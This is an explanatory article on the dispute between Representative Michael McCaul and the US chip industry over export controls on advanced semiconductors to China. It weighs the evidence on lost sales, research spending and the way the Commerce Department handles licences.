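# Michael McCaul and the semiconductor industry on the costs of chip export controls

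## McCaul, the chipmakers and the rules they disagree about

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. Export controls like these forbid the sale of certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or require a government licence for it. American chip companies say the rules cost them sales and weaken them against foreign rivals. Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, has pressed for stricter rules. Both sides made their positions public within a day of each other in July 2023, when the Biden administration was preparing to tighten the controls and the chief executives of Intel, Nvidia and Qualcomm went to Washington to argue against it.

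On Monday 17 July, the day of their meetings, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the main trade group of American chip companies, published its *SIA Statement on Potential Additional Government Restrictions on Semiconductors* (2023). It warned that "overly broad, ambiguous, and at times unilateral restrictions" could reduce the industry's competitiveness, disrupt supply chains and provoke further retaliation by China. The SIA asked the administration to hold off on further restrictions until it had consulted industry and outside experts more fully. McCaul replied the next day in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Statement Ahead of Chip CEOs Efforts to Stop U.S. Export Controls* (2023). He supported the existing controls, wanted them updated to keep state-of-the-art AI out of the hands of China's military, and said the White House "must put national security ahead of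 commercial interests."

The chipmakers had large commercial interests in China. Leonard and King (2023) report in *Chipmaker CEOs head to Washington to fight restrictions on selling to China* that the China region provided more than 60% of Qualcomm's revenue, about a quarter of Intel's and about a fifth of Nvidia's. Chinese buyers bought $180 billion of the $555.9 billion of chips sold worldwide in 2022, a little under a third, according to SIA figures in Reuters' *Chip companies, top US officials discuss China policy*.

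Bloomberg's *Chip CEOs Urge US to Study Impact of China Curbs* (2023) relied on unnamed people familiar with the discussions for its account of what the executives said in private. Nvidia's Jensen Huang reportedly told officials that limiting sales of some of his chips had merely made alternatives more popular. The executives also argued that Chinese customers were buying more of the permitted chips to do the work of the banned ones, and using good software to make up the remaining difference. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, responded publicly that Friday that the controls were narrow and that the "vast majority" of sales of American-designed chips to China had continued as before. His response does not resolve the companies' worry, which was largely about what the controls would cover next.

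McCaul and the industry mostly did not address each other. The SIA addressed "both governments" and the administration, and its statement does not name McCaul. The executives took their case to cabinet officials. McCaul addressed the White House, although the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, a trade newsletter that set the two statements side by side, reported that he had called on manufacturers to put security first. Mike Gallagher, the Wisconsin Republican who chaired a House committee on competition with China, was blunter about the companies, saying he was "alarmed" that some American chief executives kept asking for weaker controls. Most critics of the controls likewise attacked the policy without naming McCaul, so much of the disagreement has to be pieced together from what each side told the government.

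McCaul's standing in the dispute came from his committee posts. He entered the House in 2005 and chaired its Homeland Security Committee from 2013 to 2019. He then became the senior Republican on the Foreign Affairs Committee, which writes export control law and questions the officials who apply it. He chaired that committee from January 2023 to January 2025 and is now its chairman emeritus, the title his office used in *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (2026). In September 2025, he announced that he would not run for reelection.

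### How a control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the controls and decides on licences. Its main instrument is the Commerce Control List, which covers "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military uses. Each entry has a classification number, a description and a reason for control, as Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021) explain in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. A company that wants to sell a chip abroad finds the chip's number and checks whether items with that number need a licence for the destination country.

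Whether an export needs a licence also depends on the buyer and the use. Nearly all goods of American origin fall under the regulations even if they are not on the list, and an ordinary product may need a licence if it is going to a military user. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which listed exports need a licence. The same product can therefore need a licence for one Chinese firm but not for another.

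If the company does need a licence, it applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which follows the timetable in its *Part 750*. BIS has nine days to approve the application, announce an intention to refuse it, send it back, ask for missing information, or refer it to other departments, usually Defense, State and Energy. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that recommends denial must give its legal grounds, and one that sends no recommendation in time is treated as having no objection.

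When the departments disagree, the case goes to an interagency body called the Operating Committee. The Secretary of Commerce selects its chair, who considers the departments' recommendations and decides without a vote. A department that disagrees with the decision has five days to appeal to a higher committee of assistant secretaries, which votes, and can then appeal to a board of cabinet secretaries chaired by the Commerce Secretary. The last appeal is to the President. The whole process is supposed to take no more than 90 days, but the 90 days exclude time BIS spends waiting for the applicant's answers, checking on the buyer or consulting other governments, so a case can run much longer.

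The regulations also set out how officials should judge licence applications. Some get a case-by-case review, while others face a presumption of denial, under which BIS refuses unless the applicant shows good reason to approve. BIS made clear in 2023 that the presumption still allows case-by-case approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The written policy therefore does not fully determine which exports are approved, as the licences of 2025 and 2026 showed.

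### Why BIS's place in the Commerce Department matters

Commerce also promotes American exports. In 1985, the Reagan administration moved export licensing out of the department's trade-promotion arm to keep the two jobs separate. Both stayed under one Secretary, however, and BIS's mission still covers "national security, foreign policy, and economic objectives", according to *Export Controls* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress.

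McCaul and his allies see that as a conflict of interest. In 2022 Representative Jim Banks, another Republican, introduced a bill to move export controls to the Defense Department. The bill described Commerce as "inept" at reconciling security with the promotion of exports to China (quoted in WorldECR, 2022). Soon after he became chairman, McCaul threatened to take the controls away from Commerce, but in *Rep's Threat On Export Controls Puts Spotlight On China*, Doherty (2023) thought he was unlikely to follow through. McCaul's December 2023 review of BIS made a more modest proposal, that the Operating Committee decide by majority vote, which would let the other departments outvote Commerce. That month he also joined Gallagher and Representative Elise Stefanik in asking for BIS to become "a true national security agency" before Congress gave it more money, according to the House Foreign Affairs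 Committee's *McCaul, Stefanik, Gallagher Call On Commerce to Strengthen Export Controls*.

Exporters have reasons to like the current arrangement. The Commerce Department's brief includes economic harm. BIS invites public comments on its rules and takes advice from technical advisory committees, whose outside members come largely from industry. An applicant can also put its case in person to an open session of the Operating Committee. During the debate on the defence bill for fiscal 2022, members of Congress proposed an amendment on how that committee works. Trade lawyers at Bass, Berry & Sims objected in *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee* that the amendment would let any one agency's view dominate, which McCaul complains is already the case, and that it could politicise decisions worth billions of dollars.

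GAO's findings give that complaint some support, but on narrower grounds. GAO found that BIS did not give the reviewing departments ready access to all relevant information on licence applications. Officials in those departments also told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that the conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms. These findings do not establish that BIS put sales first. GAO also found that the part of BIS that handles licensing had 217 funded positions in fiscal 2013 and 218 in fiscal 2024. That lack of growth ought to concern exporters waiting for decisions about as much as Pentagon officials who want closer reviews.

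Days before the major export rules of October 2022, McCaul told an audience that BIS had escaped attention for too long and that he would be "looking under the hood of the car", as Export Compliance Daily (2022) reported. He also complained that the government's various blacklists were badly coordinated, and said industry needed a clearer picture, with a single list of companies to which sales would be refused. The SIA has asked for clearer rules too, but it and McCaul disagree about how much the rules should cover.

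### The October 7 rules and the 2023 update

The controls that set off the dispute date from 7 October 2022. BIS laid them out in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), citing China's use of advanced chips in weapons, military planning and surveillance. The rules apply at two points in the supply chain.

One set of provisions covers finished chips. BIS added certain high-performance chips, and computers containing them, to the control list, and required a licence for items going into Chinese supercomputers. It also extended the rules to some chips made abroad, so that companies could not avoid them by moving production out of the United States.

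The other provisions are meant to stop China from making such chips itself. They restrict chipmaking equipment and require a licence for items going to any factory in China that works above a set technical level. For logic chips, which do the calculating, the threshold is the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or finer, if the chip uses the newer three-dimensional transistor designs. For DRAM, a computer's working memory, it is a half-pitch (a measure of how tightly the memory cells are packed) of 18 nanometres or less, and for NAND flash, which stores data, it is 128 layers or more. BIS presumes it will deny licences for Chinese-owned factories and considers those for foreign-owned factories case by case. Americans, including engineers, also need a licence to help such factories develop or produce chips.

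Many chips fall outside the export controls, including most of the everyday ones in cars and appliances. The SIA's July 2023 statement defended access to China as the largest market for "commodity semiconductors", a slightly odd phrase to use because the October 7 rules did not restrict most of those chips.

The first reactions were restrained. The SIA said in its *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2022) that it understood the security goal, and asked the government to apply the rules in a targeted way and together with other countries. McCaul wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that the rules "appear aimed at addressing long-standing gaps", according to ExecutiveGov, and gave BIS until 15 November to send him more information.

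A gap soon appeared in the new rules, which identified restricted chips partly by interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia made versions of its two controlled processors, the A100 and H100, with that speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. It could legally sell these versions, the A800 and H800, in China. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

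BIS closed that route on 17 October 2023, three months after the executives' visit, with the package it described in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). The new rules dropped the bandwidth test and required a licence for any chip that exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new one for "performance density", roughly its computing power per unit of area. Sellers of some chips just below the line had to notify the government, which then had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. Chips for consumer products were exempt.

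The update also dealt with diversion, where controlled goods reach a forbidden buyer or use through a permitted one. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China now needed a licence wherever it took delivery, so that a Chinese firm could not avoid the controls by ordering through a foreign subsidiary. BIS also widened the range of controlled equipment and extended the chip controls to the other countries under an American arms embargo.

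The industry did not get its pause, but it did get the consumer exemption. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Statement on Commerce's Updated Rules on AI Chip Exports*, McCaul said the new rules "move the ball forward" and called for continued vigilance against workarounds. The next workaround came within weeks, when Nvidia announced three more chips for China in November, including the H20.

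### McCaul as an ally of the industry

Three years before he told the White House to put security first, McCaul had been one of the chipmakers' strongest allies in the House. On 11 June 2020, he introduced the *Creating Helpful Incentives to Produce Semiconductors for America Act* (U.S. Congress, 2020) as H.R. 7178, with Doris Matsui, a California Democrat. Senators John Cornyn and Mark Warner had introduced the Senate version the day before.

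The bill would have refunded 40% of what a company spent on chipmaking equipment or factories through 2024, with the rate falling after that, and set up a $10 billion federal programme to match state and local incentives for new plants, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill Will Help Bring Production of Semiconductors*. It also included billions more for research. McCaul was already presenting the bill as a response to China, saying it was critical to "supercharge our industry here at home" as the Chinese Communist Party tried to dominate the supply chain.

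In *CHIPS for America Act Would Strengthen U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing, Innovation* (2020), the SIA applauded the bill, H.R. 7178, and listed McCaul among the sponsors. ProPublica's *H.R.7178* lists 29 cosponsors, almost evenly split between the parties, and no major action after the day of introduction. But Congress put the CHIPS for America Act into the annual defence act for fiscal 2021, and the SIA's chief executive, John Neuffer, then thanked "Reps. Matsui and McCaul in the House" as champions of the provisions. The defence act did not fund them. Funding came with the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies and a 25% tax credit for building chip plants.

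McCaul saw subsidies and controls as compatible. At an online event in October 2020, he said that his committee was reviewing new controls on chip technology and that he was optimistic about the subsidy bill. "I'm very mindful of the private sector," he said, then added that the United States should not arm its main long-term threat, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Committee Considering New Semiconductor Export Controls*.

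The companies came to see the subsidies and the export controls as conflicting. In its July 2023 statement, the SIA argued that they needed the Chinese market for the subsidies to succeed. Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, reportedly told officials that without Chinese orders there would be much less need for projects such as the factory complex Intel planned in Ohio. He said publicly that week that China took 25% to 30% of semiconductor exports, and that with that much less market, "I need to build less factories." He was assuming the loss of nearly the whole Chinese market, far more than the October 7 rules took away or the 2023 update would take away.

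## The case that controls cost American firms and help Chinese ones

Gelsinger's remark was about factories, but most critics of the controls make a similar argument about research. It starts with the size of the Chinese market. China accounted for about $151 billion of chip demand in 2024, 24% of the world total, and American firms supplied about half of that, or $77 billion, according to *Decoupling Risks* (2025), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank.

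Those sales matter because American chip companies spend so much of their revenue on research, 17.7% in 2024. Designing a chip costs much the same however many the company sells, so each additional market makes the next design easier to pay for. Varas and Varadarajan (2020), in *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors*, a study for the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), call this a "virtuous circle". Research produces better chips, better chips win market share and higher profit margins, and the profits pay for more research. In 2018 American firms spent almost twice as much on chip research as the rest of the world combined, although their home market made up less than a quarter of world demand. The critics fear that the circle can also run backwards, with a company that loses its Chinese sales cutting research, making worse products, and then losing customers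 in other countries too.

The Chinese buyer still needs chips, and a non-American company that makes something comparable can take the order, which people in the industry call backfilling. Varas and Varadarajan estimated that for about 73% of the chips they bought in 2018, Chinese customers could turn to established non-American suppliers or emerging Chinese ones. Few of those suppliers were Chinese, and the product lines with an established Chinese supplier made up only 5% of demand.

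The last step in the argument is that Chinese buyers replace American chips with Chinese ones. A Chinese phone maker has little reason to buy an inferior domestic chip while it can get a better American one. Once it loses access, or expects to, its orders give a domestic supplier money and practice, and that supplier may eventually compete abroad. If this is right, the controls weaken the American industry and strengthen the Chinese one, the opposite of their purpose. Varas and Varadarajan thought that after a total American ban, China might in the long term meet about 85% of its own demand and hold more than 30% of the world market. They also noted that South Korea and Taiwan had needed 15 to 20 years to become leaders in memory and chip fabrication.

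### What the SIA and Nvidia said in 2025

The SIA made the substitution argument to BIS in its comments on a January 2025 rule about chip foundries, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Dept. Should Revisit Chip Controls, Industry Group Says*. It asked for a "comprehensive evaluation" of the controls of recent years, including how far foreign customers had "designed out" American chips by redesigning their products to work without them. The SIA said many customers had already switched, in an industry that earns 70% of its revenue overseas. As in 2022, it wanted other supplier countries to adopt matching controls so that their companies could not take the sales American firms lost.

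On 15 April 2025 the SIA asked BIS to "rethink" the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had issued in its final days. The rule sorted countries into three tiers and capped the computing power the middle tier could buy. Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule* reports the SIA's view that the caps would have the "perverse effect" of pushing buyers towards non-American chips, even inferior ones. The middle tier included NATO allies such as Poland. The SIA's argument was stronger here than on China, because Washington was mostly happy to supply these customers. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Senate Republicans also criticised the rule, and the Trump administration later rescinded it.

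On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20, the chip it had made for China after the 2023 update. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the change and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments, and expected to lose about $8.0 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter. *NVIDIA Posts Solid Results Despite China Ban* (Jander, 2025) reported that Nvidia's management put the whole Chinese market it was losing at $50 billion. Huang criticised the restrictions but told an analyst that he trusted President Trump's plan (CRN Asia, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang decries US export curbs*).

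Unlike the lost sales, the $4.5 billion charge came largely from the suddenness of the change, because Nvidia could not easily sell the leftover stock elsewhere. More notice would have reduced the charge, but the Congressional Research Service points out that notice also gives Chinese firms time to stockpile.

### From lost sales to research: Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia's accounts make it possible to follow the argument through with real numbers. The $2.5 billion of H20s that it could not ship and the $8.0 billion that it expected to lose come to $10.5 billion. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia spent 9.9% of its revenue on research and development, according to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. If research falls in proportion to sales, then:

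$10.5 billion × 9.9% ≈ $1.04 billion

That is about 8% of the roughly $12.9 billion that Nvidia spent on research that year, so the predicted loss is not trivial.

Nvidia's research spending instead rose to about $18.5 billion in the next fiscal year. It fell to 8.6% of revenue because revenue grew faster, by 65% to $215.9 billion. In the quarter when the H20 restriction arrived, Nvidia spent $4.0 billion on research and $14.1 billion on buying back its own shares. A company with that much spare cash can lose $10.5 billion of sales without having to cut research. Nvidia might have spent even more on research if it had kept those sales, but nothing in its accounts suggests that a lack of money was the limit.

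Demand outside China has kept growing. For the first quarter of fiscal 2027, Nvidia forecast revenue of $78.0 billion and assumed no sales of data-centre computing chips to China. Nvidia (2026) then reported $81.6 billion, up 85% in a year. Nvidia is an extreme case. A chipmaker with thinner margins and no part in the AI boom would find it harder to replace Chinese revenue, so the argument that controls hurt American firms probably fits such companies better.

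### What the models predict

The largest figures in the debate come from models of what might happen. The SIA commissioned the BCG study, though BCG takes full responsibility for its conclusions. Varas and Varadarajan divided the market into 32 product lines and estimated how many American chips Chinese customers would replace in each. They assumed that customers would replace 50% to 100% where a rival supplier held at least 10% of the world market, and none where American firms held more than 90%. They then compared two scenarios, one in which Washington kept the Entity List restrictions of the time and one in which it banned all chip sales to Chinese customers.

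ITIF's simpler model removes 10%, 25%, 50% or all of American chip sales to China and multiplies the lost revenue by 17.7%, the share of revenue the industry spends on research. ITIF acknowledges that the loss of all sales is hypothetical and that actual controls are limited. The report's acknowledgements list no outside funder.

| Model and scenario | Revenue lost | Research spending lost | Chip-industry jobs lost |
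|---|---|---|---|
| Varas and Varadarajan: existing restrictions stay | $36 billion (16%) | $5–10 billion | 15,000 |
| Varas and Varadarajan: complete ban | $83 billion (37%) | $12 billion or more (30–60%) | 37,000 |
| ITIF: 10% of Chinese sales lost | $8 billion | about $1 billion | over 8,000 |
| ITIF: 25% of Chinese sales lost | $19 billion | about $3 billion | about 20,000 |
| ITIF: all Chinese sales lost | $77 billion | about $14 billion | over 80,000 |

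In BCG's milder scenario, a company that kept research spending at a constant share of revenue would cut that spending by 13%. BCG's higher figures assume that the company also tries to give investors an adequate return while its revenue stalls or shrinks, in which case it might cut research spending by 25%.

ITIF assumes that research spending falls in proportion to revenue, which the critics need to prove. It calls this assumption conservative, because firms usually cut the ratio of research spending to revenue when revenue falls. But Nvidia's ratio fell while its revenue soared, which suggests that research budgets do not follow sales very closely in either direction. ITIF also assumes that American firms have the same share of the Chinese market in every type of chip, "though, obviously, this varies". That probably overstates their losses in memory, where South Korean companies are strong.

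The two models also differ on who gains. In ITIF's scenario of a complete loss of the Chinese market, mainland Chinese firms pick up only about $9 billion of the $77 billion, while South Korean firms gain $21 billion. Ten years later, Chinese firms have 7.3% of the world market, compared with about 6% if nothing had changed. This weakens the argument that controls build up Chinese competitors, although ITIF warns that foreign firms would spend their new revenue on research and development and could close the gap. In BCG's milder scenario, Chinese suppliers capture about half of what American firms lose.

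These estimates draw on overlapping sources, so they do not independently confirm each other. ITIF takes most of its inputs from the SIA and its market shares from a joint BCG and SIA report, then cites BCG's 2020 result as corroboration. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Costs of U.S.-China Economic Decoupling* also repeats BCG's figures.

Varas and Varadarajan of BCG predicted that if the restrictions of 2019 continued, the American share of the world market would fall from 48% to 40% within three to five years. The US government kept those restrictions and added much stronger ones, but the predicted decline did not happen. ITIF puts the American share at 50.4% in 2024, with revenue of $318 billion, up from BCG's figure of $226 billion for 2018. Chinese firms had 4.5%, well short of the roughly 7% that BCG expected. The two sets of figures come from different sources, and BCG could hardly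 have foreseen the AI boom. The American share might also have been higher still without controls.

### Losses that economists have measured

In *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, Crosignani, Han and colleagues provide better evidence of actual harm. They used a supply-chain database to find the American suppliers of Chinese organisations on the Entity List and two related BIS lists. They then compared these suppliers with firms of similar size in the same industries that also exported to China, but not to those organisations.

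The affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%. Banks lent them less and charged them more. They also dropped unlisted Chinese customers at a rate 50% to 75% higher than before, perhaps fearing that these customers would pass goods to listed firms or be listed themselves. The suppliers did not find replacement customers in the United States or allied countries within three years. These findings are the critics' strongest evidence because they show that the companies lost more than the sales the control forbade.

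The same paper supports the claims about backfilling and substitution. Listed Chinese firms formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and their total number of suppliers did not fall significantly. Revenue rose at foreign companies that already sold to them, especially those based in countries allied with the United States. Crosignani and colleagues give the example of ASML, a Dutch company whose lithography machines print circuit patterns onto chips. Chinese firms bought more of these machines for years before the Dutch government, under American pressure, restricted the sales.

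These findings cover all industries and draw on company accounts that end in 2022, so they mostly reflect the effects of listing particular customers rather than those of the October 7 rules. The researchers also did not measure research spending. Capital expenditure, the closest thing they measured, did not fall significantly, which they took as a sign that the controls had not much changed the firms' long-term investment opportunities.

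Their best-known figure, $130 billion, is a fall in the combined market value of 156 suppliers. In the days around a listing, the suppliers' shares fell about 2.5% more than expected from the overall market's movements, an average loss of $857 million per company. Market value reflects investors' expectations, and the fall may have been temporary. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* (2025, revised September 2026), another New York Fed paper, found that the affected suppliers' share prices later recovered, and it offers two possible reasons. If prices recovered because a wave of selling had passed, the $130 billion overstates the damage. If investors were demanding higher returns for holding riskier shares, some of the cost is real, because the company has to pay more to raise money.

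*CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a newer paper from the Census Bureau, used records of individual shipments to study the 2014 American restrictions on exports to Russia. Affected firms also exported less of their other products, sold less to other countries and had lower average payrolls. This pattern matches the New York Fed's findings, though the size of the effect may not carry over to controls on chip exports to China. The share of American exports that fall under controls doubled between 2010 and 2024.

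### Whether research actually fell

Andreas Schumacher examined research spending directly in *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. He took the 30 companies in a leading semiconductor share index and used their calls with investors to identify those the controls had affected. He then compared spending in the two years before and after each set of controls. After October 2022, the affected companies raised their research spending by 68% and the others by 27%.

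Controls do not make companies do more research, and Schumacher does not suggest that they do. The October 7 rules targeted chips and equipment for AI data centres, so the companies they hit also gained the most from the AI boom. His comparison for 2019, when BIS put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List, is less affected by this problem. Affected and unaffected companies both increased research by about 30% over that period, while patent filings rose 21% at the affected companies and 12% at the rest. Schumacher also found no case of managers telling investors that the controls had reduced innovation, which they would have had every reason to mention.

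The study is small, and it cannot show how much the companies would have spent without controls. Two years is also a short period in an industry where research takes a long time to yield returns. Schumacher warns against using his results to justify expanding controls indiscriminately. CSIS has also published *Collateral Damage*, which argues that controls may undercut the innovation that the CHIPS and Science Act was meant to support. Still, anyone who says that the controls have already reduced American chip research has to explain why the budgets grew.

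Some economists argue that controls can be worth their cost. Crosignani and colleagues cite a model by Liu and co-authors in which comprehensive semiconductor restrictions could raise American welfare, once the model accounts for technology passing to China. They also cite Clayton and co-authors, who argue that a dominant country may do best to impose such restrictions even if its own firms lose value. These results are theoretical and depend on how much the technology is worth to the rival. Crosignani and colleagues did not estimate that value, so their figures do not show whether the policy's benefits exceed its costs.

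### China's drive for self-reliance

China was trying to replace American chips well before 2022. In 2014 its government adopted a policy of building a world-leading industry in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service. China also restricts foreign companies' access to its market as its own firms become more capable. Some of the sales that critics count as losses from controls would therefore have disappeared anyway. Varas and Varadarajan allowed for this in BCG's study for the SIA, where they expected Chinese industrial policy alone to take two to five percentage points off the American share of the world market.

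Marco Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the New York Fed paper, debated the point with Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of CSIS in *Back & Forth 5*. He called controls "clearly a self-inflicted wound" if the United States wants to keep leverage over China, because they push Chinese firms towards independence. Girishankar and Borman accepted that controls cost sales and encourage Chinese firms to design around American products. But they argued that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency regardless, and that what matters is whether China would have advanced faster without the controls. They thought the controls had given the United States time, which is valuable only if the country uses it to invest and innovate. Macchiavelli conceded that there was "little to no empirical evidence" on how strongly controls speed up Chinese innovation.

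His own paper offers some evidence on a narrower question, finding that listed Chinese firms turned to domestic suppliers more than unlisted Chinese firms under the same national policy. Beijing's long-standing ambitions cannot easily explain that difference, so the controls probably did speed up substitution among the firms they targeted. But the paper counted supplier relationships and did not measure the quality of the replacement products. The controls still hurt a Chinese firm that has to settle for a worse chip.

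## McCaul's replies: security before sales, stricter licensing and controls by allies

McCaul's simplest answer to the economic case is that lost sales should not be weighed against a military risk. He points to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which the armed forces can take any militarily useful technology that a private Chinese company develops or buys. In the review of BIS that McCaul released in December 2023, staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) reported, as examples, that American chip technology had gone into China's hypersonic weapons programme and that a state-owned institute had imported Intel and Nvidia chips for the country's top nuclear-weapons laboratory. The staff concluded that licensing officials should presume that every Chinese buyer will divert American technology to military or surveillance use.

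This is a good reply to anyone who thinks profits matter more than weapons, but the chipmakers argue that losing the revenue from China that funds their research also weakens security. BIS accepts the principle that such losses can matter to security. *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024) lists damage to domestic innovation and the industrial base among the national security risks BIS weighs. It adds that since 1969 Congress has required the government to consider whether a buyer could get the same goods from another country.

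McCaul's staff argued that trying to outpace China through innovation alone will fail, because China subsidises its industries heavily and acquires foreign technology by theft and pressure. They concluded that the United States has to both invest and restrict exports, which fits McCaul's support for chip subsidies. They also argued that the sales are small, putting licensed exports of controlled goods to China at $1.5 billion in 2021, about 1% of all American exports there.

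That figure understates how much chipmakers could lose, because it leaves out goods that needed no licence in 2021 and chips that American companies design at home but have made in Asia. Nvidia expected to lose more than five times as much in H20 sales in one quarter of 2025. Better evidence for McCaul's position is that American chip companies' research budgets kept growing after 2022. While they keep growing, the harm to security from lost revenue is mostly a forecast, but he cannot dismiss it just by ranking security above commerce.

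### The 2023 review of BIS

McCaul also thinks the officials who weigh security against sales lean towards sales. When he released the 61-page review, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023) accused the bureau of too often putting business first. The staff interviewed current and former officials and drew extensively on Stephen Coonen, a former Defense Department export control official, as the trade newsletter WTTL noted in *McCaul Report Calls for Export Control Reform*. The review therefore favours the view of the Pentagon, which often argues with Commerce over licences.

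Its most direct evidence concerns the Operating Committee, where a Commerce official decides disputed applications without a vote. The House Foreign Affairs Committee obtained these figures from BIS:

| Fiscal year | Applications escalated | Decided without consensus | Of these, approved | Of these, denied | Decided against the majority of departments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 336 | 112 | 66 | 46 | 18 |
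| 2018 | 326 | 121 | 66 | 48 | 19 |
| 2019 | 380 | 179 | 123 | 47 | 23 |

Approvals in disputed cases nearly doubled while denials hardly changed, as McCaul's theory would predict. But the chair went against the majority only 60 times in three years, and the share of disputed cases decided that way fell from 16% to 13%. The figures don't show how many of those 60 decisions were approvals. Disputes are also rare. In fiscal 2021, fewer than 1% of more than 41,000 applications reached the Operating Committee.

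### What the 98 percent figure can show

The review's best-known figure is the "nearly 98 percent" of Commerce Control List items exported to China in 2020 without a licence. According to the Congressional Research Service (2022), American exports to China that year came to $124.6 billion, of which $22.6 billion were goods on the list. BIS required licences for $478 million of these, or 2.1%. The other $22.1 billion, or 97.9%, was exported without one.

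Most of these exporters did not need to apply for a licence, because a listed item needs one only for certain destinations, buyers and uses. The figure therefore does not mean that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved 98% of requests, or that exporters ignored the law. The review's statement that listed items "generally require" a licence obscures this. China was not a special case, since American companies exported $152.6 billion of listed goods worldwide in 2020 under the heading "no licence required", according to BIS.

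The figure does show how little of this trade officials examined in advance. The Congressional Research Service reports that since the 1990s BIS had dropped or waived many licence requirements for China, both because the technology had become widely available and because American companies wanted to sell there. This is the best support for McCaul's complaint, although several administrations shared the policy.

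The figure is also old, since it covers 2020. Until 29 June that year, exporters could send many goods controlled for national security reasons to civilian buyers in China without a licence, under an exception that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) then abolished. If the two sources count in the same way, licensed exports tripled from $478 million in 2020 to $1.5 billion in 2021. The October 7 rules came later, so the 98% does not measure how well they work.

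### Licences for Huawei and SMIC

McCaul's staff also complained that BIS approved most of the applications it did receive, even for companies on the Entity List. Between November 2020 and April 2021, it approved licences worth about $60 billion for Huawei and $40 billion for Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker. "It showed that less than 1% [of licenses] were declined," McCaul told C4ISRNET (2023).

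The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not respond when Bloomberg asked about the review, according to a reprint of the article in the trade journal AJOT. BIS gave its fullest answer in July 2024, in the paper on six years of licensing. It and other departments reviewed 3,934 applications involving Chinese firms on the Entity List between 2018 and 2023. They approved 2,641, worth about $335 billion, and denied, revoked or returned 1,293, worth $545 billion, so most of the proposed trade by value did not get a licence.

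McCaul and BIS each count licence applications in a way that favours their own case. BIS can return an application without a decision, for example because it is incomplete, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that approval rates depend on whether returned applications are counted. In the SMIC data that McCaul cited, BIS had denied one application and returned 17, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq. McCaul left out the returned applications, while BIS's refusal figures include some that may only have had paperwork problems. Approval rates are also high because exporters tend not to apply for licences they expect BIS to refuse.

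Actual sales can also be lower than the $60 billion approved, because a licence generally lasts four years and exporters often use only part of it. Many of the goods were ordinary. After August 2020, Huawei's suppliers needed licences for a wide range of foreign-made products, and BIS approved licences for office furniture and exercise equipment. According to Mondaq's figures, 105 of the 113 Huawei approvals in McCaul's data were for items that typically need no licence for China.

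On that last point, McCaul's staff fairly replied that an item can be off the control list and still be militarily useful. Before October 2022, this was true of the graphics processors used for AI. Lam Research, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, told investors in 2020 that it needed no licences "to sell anything in China."

Another possible explanation, besides favouritism, is that BIS lacked the staff to do more. Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, told a House hearing that the bureau needed at least twice its budget (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Needs More Resources, 'Culture Shift,' House Subcommittee Hears*, 2023). McCaul's own review supports this. A former official recalled having one colleague who was proficient in Mandarin, and BIS officers in China checked an average of 55 buyers a year, with roughly 4,000 licences active. Beijing has to agree to each visit. Under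 these limits, BIS might approve too many exports even if nobody there cared about sales.

### From the review to H.R. 8284

The review recommended that BIS refuse every application to send China goods controlled for national security reasons. For firms on the Entity List, it proposed a presumption of denial for all items, defined to mean that BIS would refuse "essentially in every instance". It also recommended that each listing cover a company's whole corporate network.

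Trade lawyers at Kelley Drye told exporters that licences would probably be harder to get, even for unlisted goods. In *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for "Win-At-All-Costs" Approach*, they also predicted that BIS would not argue back in public, because neither party wanted to look weak on China before an election.

The bill McCaul introduced on 15 April 2026, H.R. 8284, is much milder. His office said it would "enforce" a presumption of denial. The text of the *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026) only requires the Commerce Secretary to publish, within 90 days, the standards and factors officials should consider when applying the presumption. Commerce would consult the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, but it could still write standards that allow many approvals.

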